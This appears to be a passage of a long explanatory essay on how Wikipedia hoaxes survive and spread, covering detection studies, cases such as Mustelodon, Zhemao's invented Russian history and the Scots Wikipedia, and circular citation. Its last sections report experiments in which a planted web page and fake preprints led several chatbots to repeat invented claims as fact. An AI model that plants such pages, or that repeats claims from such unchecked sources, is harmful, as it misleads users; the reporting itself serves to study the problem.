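| Plain text (average) | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Links to other Wikipedia articles (median) | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Another article already mentioned the subject | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

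The typical hoax that patrollers catch is a block of text with no links, and most of these hoaxers opened their accounts less than an hour before posting. So the 90% figure partly reflects how crude most hoaxes are. Successful hoaxes are longer and have about as many links as real articles.

This doesn't prove that formatting saves a hoax, since someone who takes trouble over the links probably also takes trouble to invent a believable subject. But patrollers do seem to rely on formatting, because the real articles they wrongly flagged as hoaxes were about as long as other real articles but had far fewer links and much less formatting. Many were by newcomers who didn't know how a Wikipedia article should look. Kumar and colleagues point out that an editor whose honest article is deleted as a hoax may not contribute again.

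Earlier mentions of a subject elsewhere on Wikipedia are harder for a hoaxer to fake. For three quarters of articles on real subjects, the first mention appeared more than a year before the article. For 24% of successful hoaxes, it appeared less than an hour before, compared with under 5% of articles on real subjects. Users who had not logged in made 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, against 19% for real subjects. The researchers suspect that many of the logged-out users who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers themselves, but could not confirm it.

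A hoaxer also has trouble choosing believable links. The pages that a real article links to belong to the same subject, so they tend to link to one another. This is less true of the pages that a hoax links to.

### People and programs

In the experiment with paired articles, people picked the hoax in 66% of the 320 pairs, while the program that Kumar and colleagues had trained picked it in 86%. When the researchers took away the background information and let the program use only the articles' surface features, such as length and links, its accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as guessing.

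That last result was expected, since the paired articles matched on those features. The program's advantage came from the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject and the pattern of links. The participants couldn't see any of this information, but it is public on Wikipedia, and a suspicious reader can look up an author's previous edits without knowing anything about the article's subject.

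The program was right 92% of the time on a test with equal numbers of successful hoaxes and real articles. It would still raise many false alarms across Wikipedia, where real articles vastly outnumber hoaxes. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax and the program judges 92% of each kind correctly. Out of a million articles, it would flag 920 of the 1,000 hoaxes along with 79,920 real articles, so about one alarm in 88 would be right. Editors could limit their checks to the most suspicious articles, but they would then miss hoaxes that look less suspicious.

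Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, tested how well programs can recognise a hoax from its text, using 311 hoaxes and about 30,000 real articles on similar topics. The writing was almost indistinguishable by simple measures. The typical sentence had 21 words in the real articles and 22 in the hoaxes, and their reading difficulty was 9.4 and 9.5 school grades by a standard formula. The hoaxes were shorter, with a median of 1,057 words against 1,777 for the real articles. Kumar and colleagues had found successful hoaxes to be nearly twice as long as real articles, probably because they used real articles that were as new as the hoaxes, and most new articles are very short.

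The researchers then trained several language models on the full texts and scored them with F1, which is 1 only if a model finds every hoax and raises no false alarms. The best model scored 0.84 with two real articles for every hoax and 0.79 with a hundred. Most of the others did much worse as the proportion of real articles grew, and one fell from 0.67 to 0.11. General-purpose chat models given only instructions and a few examples scored no higher than 0.59, on a slightly different version of F1. All of these models were small, and some were already old in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

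A simple program that used only the dates of an article's edits did about as well as the best text model, with scores from 0.80 to 0.88. Hoaxes tend to get a burst of edits when they are new and another at the end, with very few in between. The final burst comes largely from the hoax's discovery and the deletion discussion, so a program trained on complete histories can learn to recognise hoaxes that editors have already caught, which doesn't help find the rest. The long quiet period is a more useful sign, but many genuine articles on minor subjects are also rarely edited.

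### Readers and attention

A lack of readers explains only part of a hoax's survival, since some hoaxes lasted even though many people read them. Kumar and colleagues found 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views and 24 with more than 10,000. Of the hoaxes that lasted at least a week, 1% averaged 100 or more views a day.

Attention may also affect where hoaxes appear in the first place. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 hoaxes from Wikipedia's own list. They looked at the traffic to the pages that each hoax linked to, as a rough measure of interest in its topic, in the week before and the week after its creation. With *B* for the median traffic before and *A* for the median after, they calculated

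(*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

The result is positive if the topic had more readers before the article appeared than after. The study then subtracted the average result for all the real articles created on the same day. The difference was positive for 75 of the 83 hoaxes, with a mean of 0.123. If traffic around the real articles had been the same before and after, this would correspond to about 28% more traffic before a hoax than after it.

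So hoaxers seem to write about topics that people have just been reading about. A burst of interest might give them the idea or lead them to expect an audience, but the study can't show which. Links are also a poor guide to an article's topic, since many lead to general pages such as "United States of America". Wikipedia's list contains only hoaxes that lasted more than a month or got into the news, so hoaxers who were caught at once may behave differently. The paper's confidence interval for the mean, 0.1227 to 0.1234, looks far too narrow for a sample of 83 hoaxes in which eight showed the opposite pattern, but the other 75 are a large majority whatever the correct interval is.

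Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke cite this study as finding the opposite, that hoaxes attract more attention after their creation. The study is real and on the right subject, so a reader would catch the mistake only by checking whether it supports the claim.

### Mustelodon

The Wikipedia article on Mustelodon, a supposed extinct mammal, appeared in November 2005, two years before patrol began, and lasted 14 years and 9 months. *The longest-running hoax* (Enwebb, The Signpost, 2020) describes how it was discovered. On 7 August 2020, Rextron, one of a group of palaeontology editors, became suspicious of the article, which had no references. It placed the first fossil find at Lago Nandarajo, "near the northern border of Panama". The group found that there was no such place, and Panama has sea to the north.

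In September 2008, an editor had already proposed deleting the article because it had no references and no peer-reviewed journal seemed to mention the animal. Another editor removed the proposal without giving a reason, and the article stayed for almost twelve more years. In terms of the detection chain, a reader had suspected the claim, checked it and acted, but one unexplained objection was enough to stop the deletion, and nobody followed it up.

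By 2020 there were versions in Catalan, Spanish, Dutch and Serbian. Someone had added a note to the Serbian article warning that the scientific literature didn't mention the animal and that all the information came from the English Wikipedia. The note was accurate, but it was in Serbian at the bottom of the page, and the English article stayed up. In August 2020 an editor objected to deleting the English version as a blatant hoax, so editors had to discuss it first. The discussion ended on 12 August, five days after Rextron's discovery.

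The article had only a couple of views a day. Over its lifetime that still adds up to roughly 10,000, including visits by editors.

Falsehoods can last for years on Wikipedia even after experts have publicly exposed them. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors took a median of 228 days to remove or change citations of retracted papers in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven years in the life sciences. The journals had already done the difficult part by retracting the papers, and somebody only had to connect the retraction notice with the Wikipedia page. But the researchers found a "fundamental disconnect" between the records of retractions and the way Wikipedia's editors work.

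### Jacob Isaacson

The article on Jacob Isaacson lasted even longer than the one on Mustelodon. It described an American composer who lived from 1911 to 1980, invented a musical notation called Colortone and played down his links with Fluxus, an experimental art movement. It went up on 29 June 2008, seven months after patrol began, and stayed for more than 17 years.

In February 2026 an editor proposed deleting the article on Isaacson for lack of reliable sources. Searches on Google, Google Scholar and the Internet Archive had found only one mention, in the programme of a July 2008 film festival where Scott Johnston and Matthew Eaton were to perform Isaacson's last "Colortone Experiment". The editor thought at this point that Isaacson was probably a real but very obscure composer whose family or fans had written the article. The lack of sources couldn't settle whether Isaacson had existed,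 because a minor experimental musician who died in 1980 might well have left no trace online.

The account that created the article had edited only one other, on a band called Pram. Eaton was a member of Pram, and Johnston had worked with the band. The editor emailed an address on Pram's Facebook page, and within an hour Eaton replied, apologising and explaining that he had invented Isaacson for the performance, which was partly about misinformation. The editor was curious enough to check the public editing history and send an email, and needed no knowledge of experimental music to confirm the hoax.

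The article did little harm, because it got less than one view a day from human readers and no other article linked to it. The editor who exposed it thinks an article like this would not last an hour under Wikipedia's present rules. That is probably true of an article without sources, but the rules mainly affect new pages. Tens of thousands of unsourced articles more than ten years old remain. Most are probably genuine, but a few may be hoaxes like the Isaacson article.

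The record for how long a Wikipedia hoax has survived can rise even if oversight isn't getting worse. The longest known survival was under ten years in April 2015 and nearly fifteen in August 2020. Wikipedia began in 2001, so no hoax could have lasted fifteen years before 2016. Most of the hoaxes on Wikipedia's list date from 2005 to 2007, according to Elebiary and Ciampaglia, and any from those years that are still undiscovered keep getting older.

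## What happens when almost nobody can read the sources?

Anyone who searched a library catalogue could have exposed the Bicholim conflict as a hoax. Checking an article on medieval Russia was harder for readers of the Chinese Wikipedia, because few of them knew Russian. By 2022, an editor called Zhemao had written more than 200 linked articles on Russian history, mixing real princes and towns with invented wars, mines and uprisings.

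### The silver mine at Kashin

Zhemao's best-known article described a huge silver mine at Kashin, a real town in Russia's Tver region. The medieval principality of Tver and the dukes of Moscow were real rivals. In Zhemao's version, they fought over the mine in a series of wars from 1305 to 1485, and some 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen worked there, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. Vice World News, as excerpted in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, reports that in her account peasants discovered the silver in 1344. If both reports describe the articles correctly, Zhemao dated the start of the wars 39 years before the discovery of the silver.

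Zhemao also described the soil and the refining process. Another article, about three invented Tatar uprisings of the seventeenth century, was almost as long as *The Great Gatsby* and included a map she had drawn.

In an apology published in June 2022, Zhemao said that she was a housewife with a high-school education. She couldn't read Russian or English, so she had put scholarly articles through a translation tool and filled the gaps from her imagination. Each invention left something else unexplained, so she wrote more articles to explain it.

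Reports disagree about how long the hoaxes went on. According to Sixth Tone, she began in 2010 with false stories about a corrupt Chinese official, turned to Russia in 2012 and created 206 articles over more than ten years. Vice says she wrote all 206 from 2019 onwards. One of her extra accounts may explain part of the confusion, because its history went back to 2010 but she took it over only in 2019. If Vice is right, most of the articles lasted three years or less, and the "decade" in the headlines applies only to her earliest edits.

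### Why experienced editors believed her

Zhemao wrote in her profile that she was a diplomat's daughter with a doctorate in world history from Moscow State University and a Russian husband. In early 2022, an established editor gave her a barnstar, an award Wikipedia editors give each other for good work. The Ukrainian news site Mezha.Media, summarising Vice's report, names him as Eric Liu. He had thought her "a rare talent" because Wikipedia lacked writers who knew medieval Russia. The same shortage meant that hardly anyone could tell her contributions were false.

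A doctorate is usually good evidence of expertise because it takes years to earn. But Wikipedia editors work under pseudonyms and don't have to prove who they are, so anyone can claim a doctorate in their profile within seconds. The English Wikipedia had the same problem in 2007, when an editor called Essjay turned out to have invented his academic credentials.

Zhemao also ran at least four other accounts that supported her. She used one to pose as a doctoral student of Russian history at Peking University who knew Zhemao personally. At least once, she held a public conversation with another of her own accounts.

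Invented supporters are persuasive because agreement among independent people is strong evidence. Suppose an editor thinks an article is equally likely to be true or false, and that a knowledgeable person would vouch for a true article 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Each independent supporter then triples the odds that the article is true, so four of them raise the odds from even to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the author runs all four accounts, their support is not evidence, because they would vouch for the article whether it was true or false. Other editors saw only what looked like separate people agreeing.

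Sixth Tone describes her writing as boring enough to pass for an encyclopedia. One volunteer, quoted by Mezha.Media, said that editors checked new material only for blatant plagiarism and "proper sources", and that her sources were very hard to verify.

The number of articles also helped Zhemao. Hoaxers usually have trouble choosing believable links, but she could link to related articles she had written herself. John Yip, an experienced editor of the Chinese Wikipedia, told Vice that the articles formed "a system that can exist on its own".

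Zhemao's account of the Soviet Union's deportation of Chinese people, a real event, even won "featured" status. According to The Signpost's *In the media* (2022), translations then appeared in the English, Arabic, Russian, Ukrainian and Romanian editions. The Russian translation reached people who could read Russian sources, but editors substantially revised it only after the hoax became public. They revised the English version then too, but the other three had not been substantially revised by August 2022. Translators can accurately translate a false sentence without opening its source, and the article's featured status gave them a reason to trust the original.

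### How a novelist found out

Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, came across the silver mine while looking for ideas. To learn more, he compared the Chinese articles with their Russian equivalents. The Russian articles were shorter or did not exist, and some of the people in the Chinese articles appeared in neither the Russian nor the English edition.

Somebody who can't read Russian can still see that a Russian article is short or missing. This is only a hint that something is wrong, since an enthusiast may have written more in one language than anyone has in another. But it would be strange for Russian editors to overlook one of the largest mines in their country's history. Comparing languages would have been less useful for the deportation article, because its translations repeated Zhemao's account.

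Yifan then checked the footnotes. One cited for a passage on medieval mining led to a paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century, and some of the cited pages or editions did not exist. The Russian speakers he consulted could not find her lengthy wars in Russian historical records.

Some of the references would have passed a quick check that the source existed. Zhemao cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia, which is a real and famous work. To find out whether Solovyov mentioned the mine, a reader would have had to search up to 29 volumes in Russian.

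Yifan published his findings in June 2022 on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Volunteers went through Zhemao's contributions to nearly 300 articles, and some wrote to experts for help separating fact from fiction. By 17 June, they had deleted most of the articles she had created and undone her edits to others. They kept a few entries that other people had improved. They blocked her accounts permanently. In July they were still finding more articles to review.

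Even journalists reporting on the hoax had trouble telling what was real. Sixth Tone at first assumed that Zhemao had invented the town as well as the mine, and repeated her misspelling of its name. Its staff discovered the mistake when they read a report on Meduza, a Russian-language news site, through Google Translate. People who can't check a subject may believe a hoax and then, once it is exposed, doubt things that are true. The editors therefore needed outside experts for the clean-up. Deleting everything Zhemao had touched would have removed real history too.

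### A third of the Scots Wikipedia

Scots is a language of Scotland closely related to English. According to Verdict, the 2011 census counted 1.5 million speakers, so many people could have judged whether an article was in proper Scots. But in August 2020, a Reddit user revealed that an American who did not speak the language had written much of the Scots Wikipedia.

The editor, who had started as a teenager, created over 23,000 articles, according to *Scots Wikipedia*, a 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the edition. That would be nearly two fifths of the edition if Gizmodo Australia's total of about 60,000 is right, though the share is usually given as "a third". The editor apparently took English text and looked up each word in an online dictionary, and according to The Herald, words with no Scots equivalent there stayed in English. Daring Fireball's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia Was Written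 by an American* (2020) quotes a typical result from a page on the film *Million Dollar Baby*: "This film is aboot an unnerappreciatit boxin trainer."

The editor wasn't trying to deceive anyone and later wrote, "I meant the best," so these articles weren't hoaxes. The facts may often have been right too, since parts of the text came from the English Wikipedia, and in that case checking whether the sources supported the text would have found nothing wrong. A reader needed to compare the articles with the way Scots speakers actually write, which footnotes about boxing films don't show.

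Readers and other editors seem to have judged the editor's work by its volume and by the editor's position as an administrator, who could delete pages and block other users. Anyone who looked through the edition to see how Scots editors usually spelled a word would often have found this editor's own spelling, so a mistake repeated across many articles could look like a convention.

There had been warnings. In 2014 Jane C. Hu wrote in the online magazine Slate that the site read like a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, according to WordDisk's *Scots Wikipedia*. Hu also reported that an editor had proposed closing the site, thinking it was a practical joke. Like the reader who noticed Shivaji's age in the Bicholim article, this editor saw that something was odd but explained it wrongly. Scots is a real language and the edition was a serious project, so other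 editors had good reason to reject the proposal, even if the writing was as bad as it looked.

Ryan Dempsey, who posted on Reddit as Ultach, got further by looking at the public editing history. The poor writing could have been the work of many learners, each making a few mistakes, but he found that one account was responsible for a huge number of the articles. Any visitor could have looked up the same records, but somebody had to recognise that the Scots was bad and wonder who had written it.

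Most Scots speakers probably had little reason to visit Scots Wikipedia, because they can read English and the English Wikipedia covers far more subjects. So a language may have over a million speakers and still have almost nobody checking its encyclopedia.

The Herald reported that a group of Scots enthusiasts then set out to correct the articles. At ten minutes per article, a competent speaker would need about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to correct 23,000 articles. Daring Fireball quotes a report that the only options seemed to be deleting the whole edition or restoring it to its state in 2012. Restoring the old version would have been quick, but it would have thrown away years of work by people who did know Scots.

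Ultach thought the editor had possibly done more damage to Scots than anyone else in history, but Verdict reported that others considered the harm less severe. Nobody measured how many people learned bad Scots from the site. The articles could still harm the reputation of a language that many people already dismiss as badly spelled English, and Verdict notes that researchers sometimes struggle to fund work to protect it.

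### The Greenlandic Wikipedia and machine translation

On 12 September 2025, the volunteer Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the decision reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible.

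Much of the nonsense came from machine translation. Contributors first used experimental Greenlandic translation tools and later AI tools such as Google Translate. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to outsiders. The translations contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities. People who could not read Greenlandic could judge the text only by its appearance, which the tools got roughly right.

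The edition's only active administrator had academic expertise in Greenlandic and had been finding and deleting machine-made text. But someone who doesn't know the language can paste in a translation in a minute, while the administrator has to read it before deciding whether to delete it. One person might keep up with this for a while, but would have little time left to write good articles and nobody to take over when they left.

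The committee also mentioned that people in Greenland seemed to view the site negatively, and that bad text could misrepresent the language, a risk that would grow if AI models learned from it. Closing the edition stops new nonsense from appearing there and is reasonable when nobody can maintain the site, but it also removes a place where Greenlandic speakers might have started writing. The committee tried to limit this loss by moving any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers develop new language editions and could use it later.

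Larger editions have more people to deal with the same problem. The English Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles, according to International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), and has a volunteer project to clean up AI text. A small edition could quickly adopt the same ban, but it would still need someone who can recognise AI-generated text in its language.

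Translation errors are easier to catch when bilingual readers can compare the two versions. *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report about contributors who were paid to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Editors discovered that the AI had added errors, so they restricted some of these contributors and introduced new rules. Holwerda, who worked as a professional translator for over 15 years, argues that translators need a deep understanding of both languages and cultures, and that nobody can translate well by substituting words. The Scots articles are an extreme example of the bad translations that word substitution produces.

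### When administrators block the corrections

Finding more people who can read a Wikipedia edition doesn't help if the people in charge reject their corrections. This happened on the Croatian Wikipedia, which plenty of readers could check, since Croatian has several million speakers and most Serbian and Bosnian speakers can read it too.

In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of the Croatian edition. The expert concluded that a group of administrators had effectively controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020, distorting articles to suit their nationalist politics and obstructing editors who disagreed. Among other things, they gave a favourable picture of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany during the Second World War.

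Croatian newspapers reported on the slanted articles in 2013, and the education minister, Željko Jovanović, warned students against using them, but the group stayed in control for about seven more years. Readers had suspected the articles, checked them and spoken up. The detection chain failed only at the last step, because administrators could undo a correction and block whoever had made it. The editors who remained were more likely to agree with the group, which made its version look like the consensus of the whole community.

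An outsider who can't read the language will find it hard to tell a captured edition from one that merely lacks reviewers. The Greenlandic and Scots administrators both had a great deal of power over a small site, but the Greenlandic one used it to remove bad text while the Scots one was writing bad text. Page counts and lists of administrators don't show this difference. Complaints are a better clue, because the administrators of a captured edition leave a record of blocked editors and rejected corrections, while an edition that nobody qualified reads may have no complaints. Some complaints are unfair, though, so the outsider still needs advice from people who know the language and have no stake in the dispute.

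The remedies differ too. Volunteers who know Scots can repair Scots articles once they organise. In an edition captured by its administrators, volunteers who tried this might be blocked within a day, so somebody from outside has to remove the administrators first.

On 13 September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of the Chinese Wikipedia and took administrator rights away from twelve, according to KidzSearch's *Controversies about Chinese Wikipedia*. It had spent a year investigating "infiltration concerns" and found that a group of about 300 users linked to mainland China had manipulated elections for administrators. Fast Company Middle East reports that the abuses behind the bans included an assault on another editor after a meeting in 2018. One pro-Beijing editor, in turn, said that opponents had published personal information about him and a colleague.

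The Foundation was investigating who controlled the site and how they treated other editors, which didn't require checking footnotes about Tver. Zhemao received her barnstar a few months after the bans, and her article about an invented silver mine stayed in the encyclopedia until the following June.

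## How does an unchecked falsehood come to look confirmed?

Zhemao ran extra accounts to make it look as if other people agreed with her. Real newspapers and books can give a hoax the same kind of support if their writers take facts from Wikipedia. This usually happens in four steps:

1. Somebody adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article, with a poor source or none.
2. A journalist or author copies the claim without mentioning Wikipedia.
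3. An editor looks for a source for the claim, finds the newspaper or book, and adds it to the article as a reference.
4. Other writers see a claim with a respectable reference and repeat it, which gives editors more sources to cite.

An unchecked falsehood can come to look confirmed through circular citation, in which a page cites a source that took the claim from that same page. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in a 2011 comic strip.

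Only the first person has to be dishonest. The editor in the third step is doing what Wikipedia asks of its editors. The new reference passes a check that the source exists, because the newspaper is real, and even a check that the source supports the claim, because the newspaper did print it. To expose the circle, somebody has to find out where the newspaper got the claim.

Dates can help show whether a source is independent of the claim it supports. In 2007 an editor wrote in Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the statement in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011. That source appeared four years after the original edit, so its author may have copied the claim from Wikipedia. The linguist Ben Zimmer later traced the word to the 2007 edit.

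### The inventor of the toaster

On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a student called Alex then replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him. Alex wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters' toaster among life-changing British inventions.

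A year later, Alex wrote a whole article about MacMasters, with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* lists details including a lifespan from 1865 to 1927, studies at the University of Edinburgh and a drunken epiphany. Alex kept adding more ridiculous claims, such as that MacMasters had helped develop lighting for the London Underground. He told the BBC that when the media picked up some of these claims, he cited the media and "they would become fact".

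More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the toaster's inventor. Brand Scotland, a Scottish government website, presented the electric toaster as proof of Scottish inventiveness, and a Scottish primary school spent a day on activities in his memory. In 2018 the Bank of England included him among 989 apparently eligible candidates for the new £50 note, though it dropped him after further checks. By then, a sceptic who looked outside Wikipedia would have found many sources that seemed to confirm the claim.

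In July 2022, a 15-year-old named Adam looked up the MacMasters article after a teacher mentioned it, and thought the photograph looked edited. He said so on Reddit, still believing that MacMasters had existed. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinises Wikipedia, shared the post, and within a day Wikipedia editors had nominated the article for deletion. Adam could judge the photograph himself, but anyone who checked the references was relying on writers who might have copied the article.

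Almost everybody knows what a toaster is, but its history is a niche subject, so the BBC's reporter had to ask toaster collectors and museum curators who really deserved the credit. They pointed to Frank Shailor, who in 1909 applied for a patent on General Electric's D-12, apparently the first commercially successful electric toaster.

### A god in a book

A false claim can gain outside support even if Wikipedia never cites that support. In 2005, an anonymous user created an article on Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Australian Aboriginal god of physical might and earthly knowledge. The name is "Jared Owens" with the letters spaced differently. IOL reports that one person corrected the article's grammar in 2006 and another flagged its lack of sources in 2009. In November 2014, an anonymous user failed to find the god in several reliable works on Aboriginal religion and tagged the article as a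 possible hoax. An administrator deleted it in March 2015.

By then the god had appeared in Matthew McCormick's book *Atheism and the Case Against Christ*, according to The Journal, and still had an entry in the Polish Wikipedia. An editor trying to fix the missing sources could have searched for the god's name, found McCormick's book and cited it, which would have made the sourcing circular. The user who spotted the hoax made a more useful check by looking in works on Aboriginal religion, which should have mentioned the god if people had really worshipped him.

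Circular citation can also keep an error in place after people have noticed it. In 2009 a Wikipedia editor gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. Primary sources confirmed a 1989 release, but the wrong year was hard to remove because the BBC is normally reliable. Editors corrected it only after a television station reported on the mistake in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

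### Ten copies of one page

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a writer who researches it independently would report it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, so one report raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and ten raise the odds to about a million to one.

Now suppose one writer researched the question and published a page, and ten others copied it without checking it. The copies would appear whether the claim was true or false, like the support from Zhemao's extra accounts, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

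Some writers do check. If each of the ten has a one in ten chance of catching a false claim and leaving it out, a false claim has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of getting past all of them. A true claim always gets past them, so ten repetitions multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

| What the reader finds (invented numbers) | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
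|---|---|---|
| One researched page | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| That page and ten unchecked copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| That page and ten copies, each with a one in ten chance of catching an error | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Ten independent reports | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Even 92% is too high, because the calculation assumes that only ten writers saw the page and that all of them repeated the claim. Writers who find that a claim is false usually leave it out. If 100 writers read the page and 90 dropped the claim, a reader would still see only the ten repetitions.

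### Data voids

Copies mislead people most when there is nothing else to find. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd use "data void" to describe a search term for which little reliable material exists. A false page about a subject nobody else has covered can come first in the search results, whereas one about Napoleon's birthplace has to compete with thousands of accurate pages, so few people will see it.

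Inventing a name is the easiest way to create a data void. No historian of religion had published a page explaining that Jar'Edo Wens was not a god, because nobody had reason to before the hoax appeared. So anyone who searched for the name could find only the hoax and whatever had copied it. One web page may be enough, since the hoaxer doesn't need to outrank experts or keep up a campaign.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so they run into data voids too. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily someone could exploit this. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had been tipped off that people were manipulating chatbots' answers by publishing articles on their own websites. So he published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic.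 The article ranked him first, citing an imaginary South Dakota championship.

The false ranking took about 20 minutes to write, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Within 24 hours, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it as fact, while Anthropic's Claude reportedly wasn't fooled. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's figures for searches on the topic were a flat line, which made the topic easy to dominate. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain writes that a growing number of people have discovered the trick.

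This was one article on one silly question, so it can't show how often chatbots repeat planted claims. The claim was also harmless enough that a person might have passed it on. But a company could just as easily plant an article recommending its own product.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, still presented the hoax as fact on 24 February, according to The Donut. A day later, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had correctly identified the article as a deliberate fake. But Grok's answer also described Germain's experiment. News coverage had filled the data void by then, so the answer doesn't show that Grok would have rejected the article without that coverage.

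### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led a similar test with higher stakes. In 2024 her team invented "bixonimania", a condition supposedly caused by staring at screens too long and rubbing one's eyes. Futurism reports that the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review.

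The scientists who invented the disease left obvious clues that it was fake. Their paper included the sentence "this entire paper is made up", according to *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its supposed author had an AI-generated portrait and worked at the nonexistent Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, a city that doesn't exist either.

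Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition. According to The Slop, a news site, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, put its prevalence at one in 90,000. Futurism and the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) also name ChatGPT. These accounts shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because at least Futurism's relies on Stokel-Walker's report for Nature.

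Some researchers also repeated the claim, citing the fake studies in peer-reviewed articles. One article, in the medical journal Cureus, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of a real condition that darkens the skin around the eyes. The references would have passed a check that the studies existed, but anyone who read the studies attentively would have seen that they were fake. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature contacted the journal. Until then, a chatbot asked about bixonimania could have cited a peer-reviewed article instead of an unreviewed preprint.

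The preprint server no longer hosts the two studies, and a search for bixonimania now turns up reports of the experiment. A chatbot that gives the right answer about the disease today may only be repeating those reports. Researchers would have to invent another disease to test whether chatbots have become less likely to present a fake one as real.

### Live search and training

A chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood because it found the page through live search or because the page was in the text the model was trained on. The hot dog claim almost certainly spread through live search, because it appeared in answers within 24 hours and developers take months to train and release a model. Schneier's title refers to training data, so it doesn't fit this experiment well. Chatbots probably first found bixonimania through search too, but the fake studies were online long enough to get into the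 training data of later models.

The difference affects how people can correct the error. With live search, the answer can change as soon as somebody deletes the page or publishes a better one. The chatbot often links to the page, so a user can see that the only evidence for a hot dog champion is the champion's own website. Wikipedia's readers rarely open its references, though, so few chatbot users may open the link.

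Deleting a page does not remove its claim from a model that learned it in training. When the model answers from that training, the user gets no link, because the model didn't fetch a page. Copies of a claim can also outlast the original page. Wikipedia removed the MacMasters article, but books that had repeated it remained, as did printed copies of the Bicholim article. A model trained on the books about MacMasters could learn the toaster story as fact unless somebody knows to remove it or the training data also includes reports of the hoax.

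A user can often tell which kind of repetition it is by asking the question again with web search turned off. If the model still names Germain as the hot dog champion, it must have learned this in training. The test is less conclusive for ordinary claims, because models also make errors that don't come from a false page.

### Grokipedia

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström planted their claims by hand. AI systems can also write the pages that other AI systems cite. On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits.

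In January 2026, The Guardian asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, just over a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, these included answers about Iran's political institutions and the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions questions about the British historian Richard Evans. The Guardian had already debunked some of the claims about Evans.

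ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the 2021 attack on the US Capitol or the HIV/AIDS epidemic. Data voids would explain this, since both subjects have plenty of better sources. But Dataconomy says Grokipedia's inaccuracies on these topics were already widely known, which may be why ChatGPT avoided it. A dozen or so questions chosen by journalists can't show which explanation is right.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Guardian that the company tries to use a wide variety of public sources and points of view. That reply doesn't address whether Grokipedia is reliable on the questions ChatGPT uses it for. Claude also cited Grokipedia in some answers, according to Dataconomy. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reported that ChatGPT had not listed Grokipedia as a source at all, which conflicts with the other accounts and is probably a mistake.

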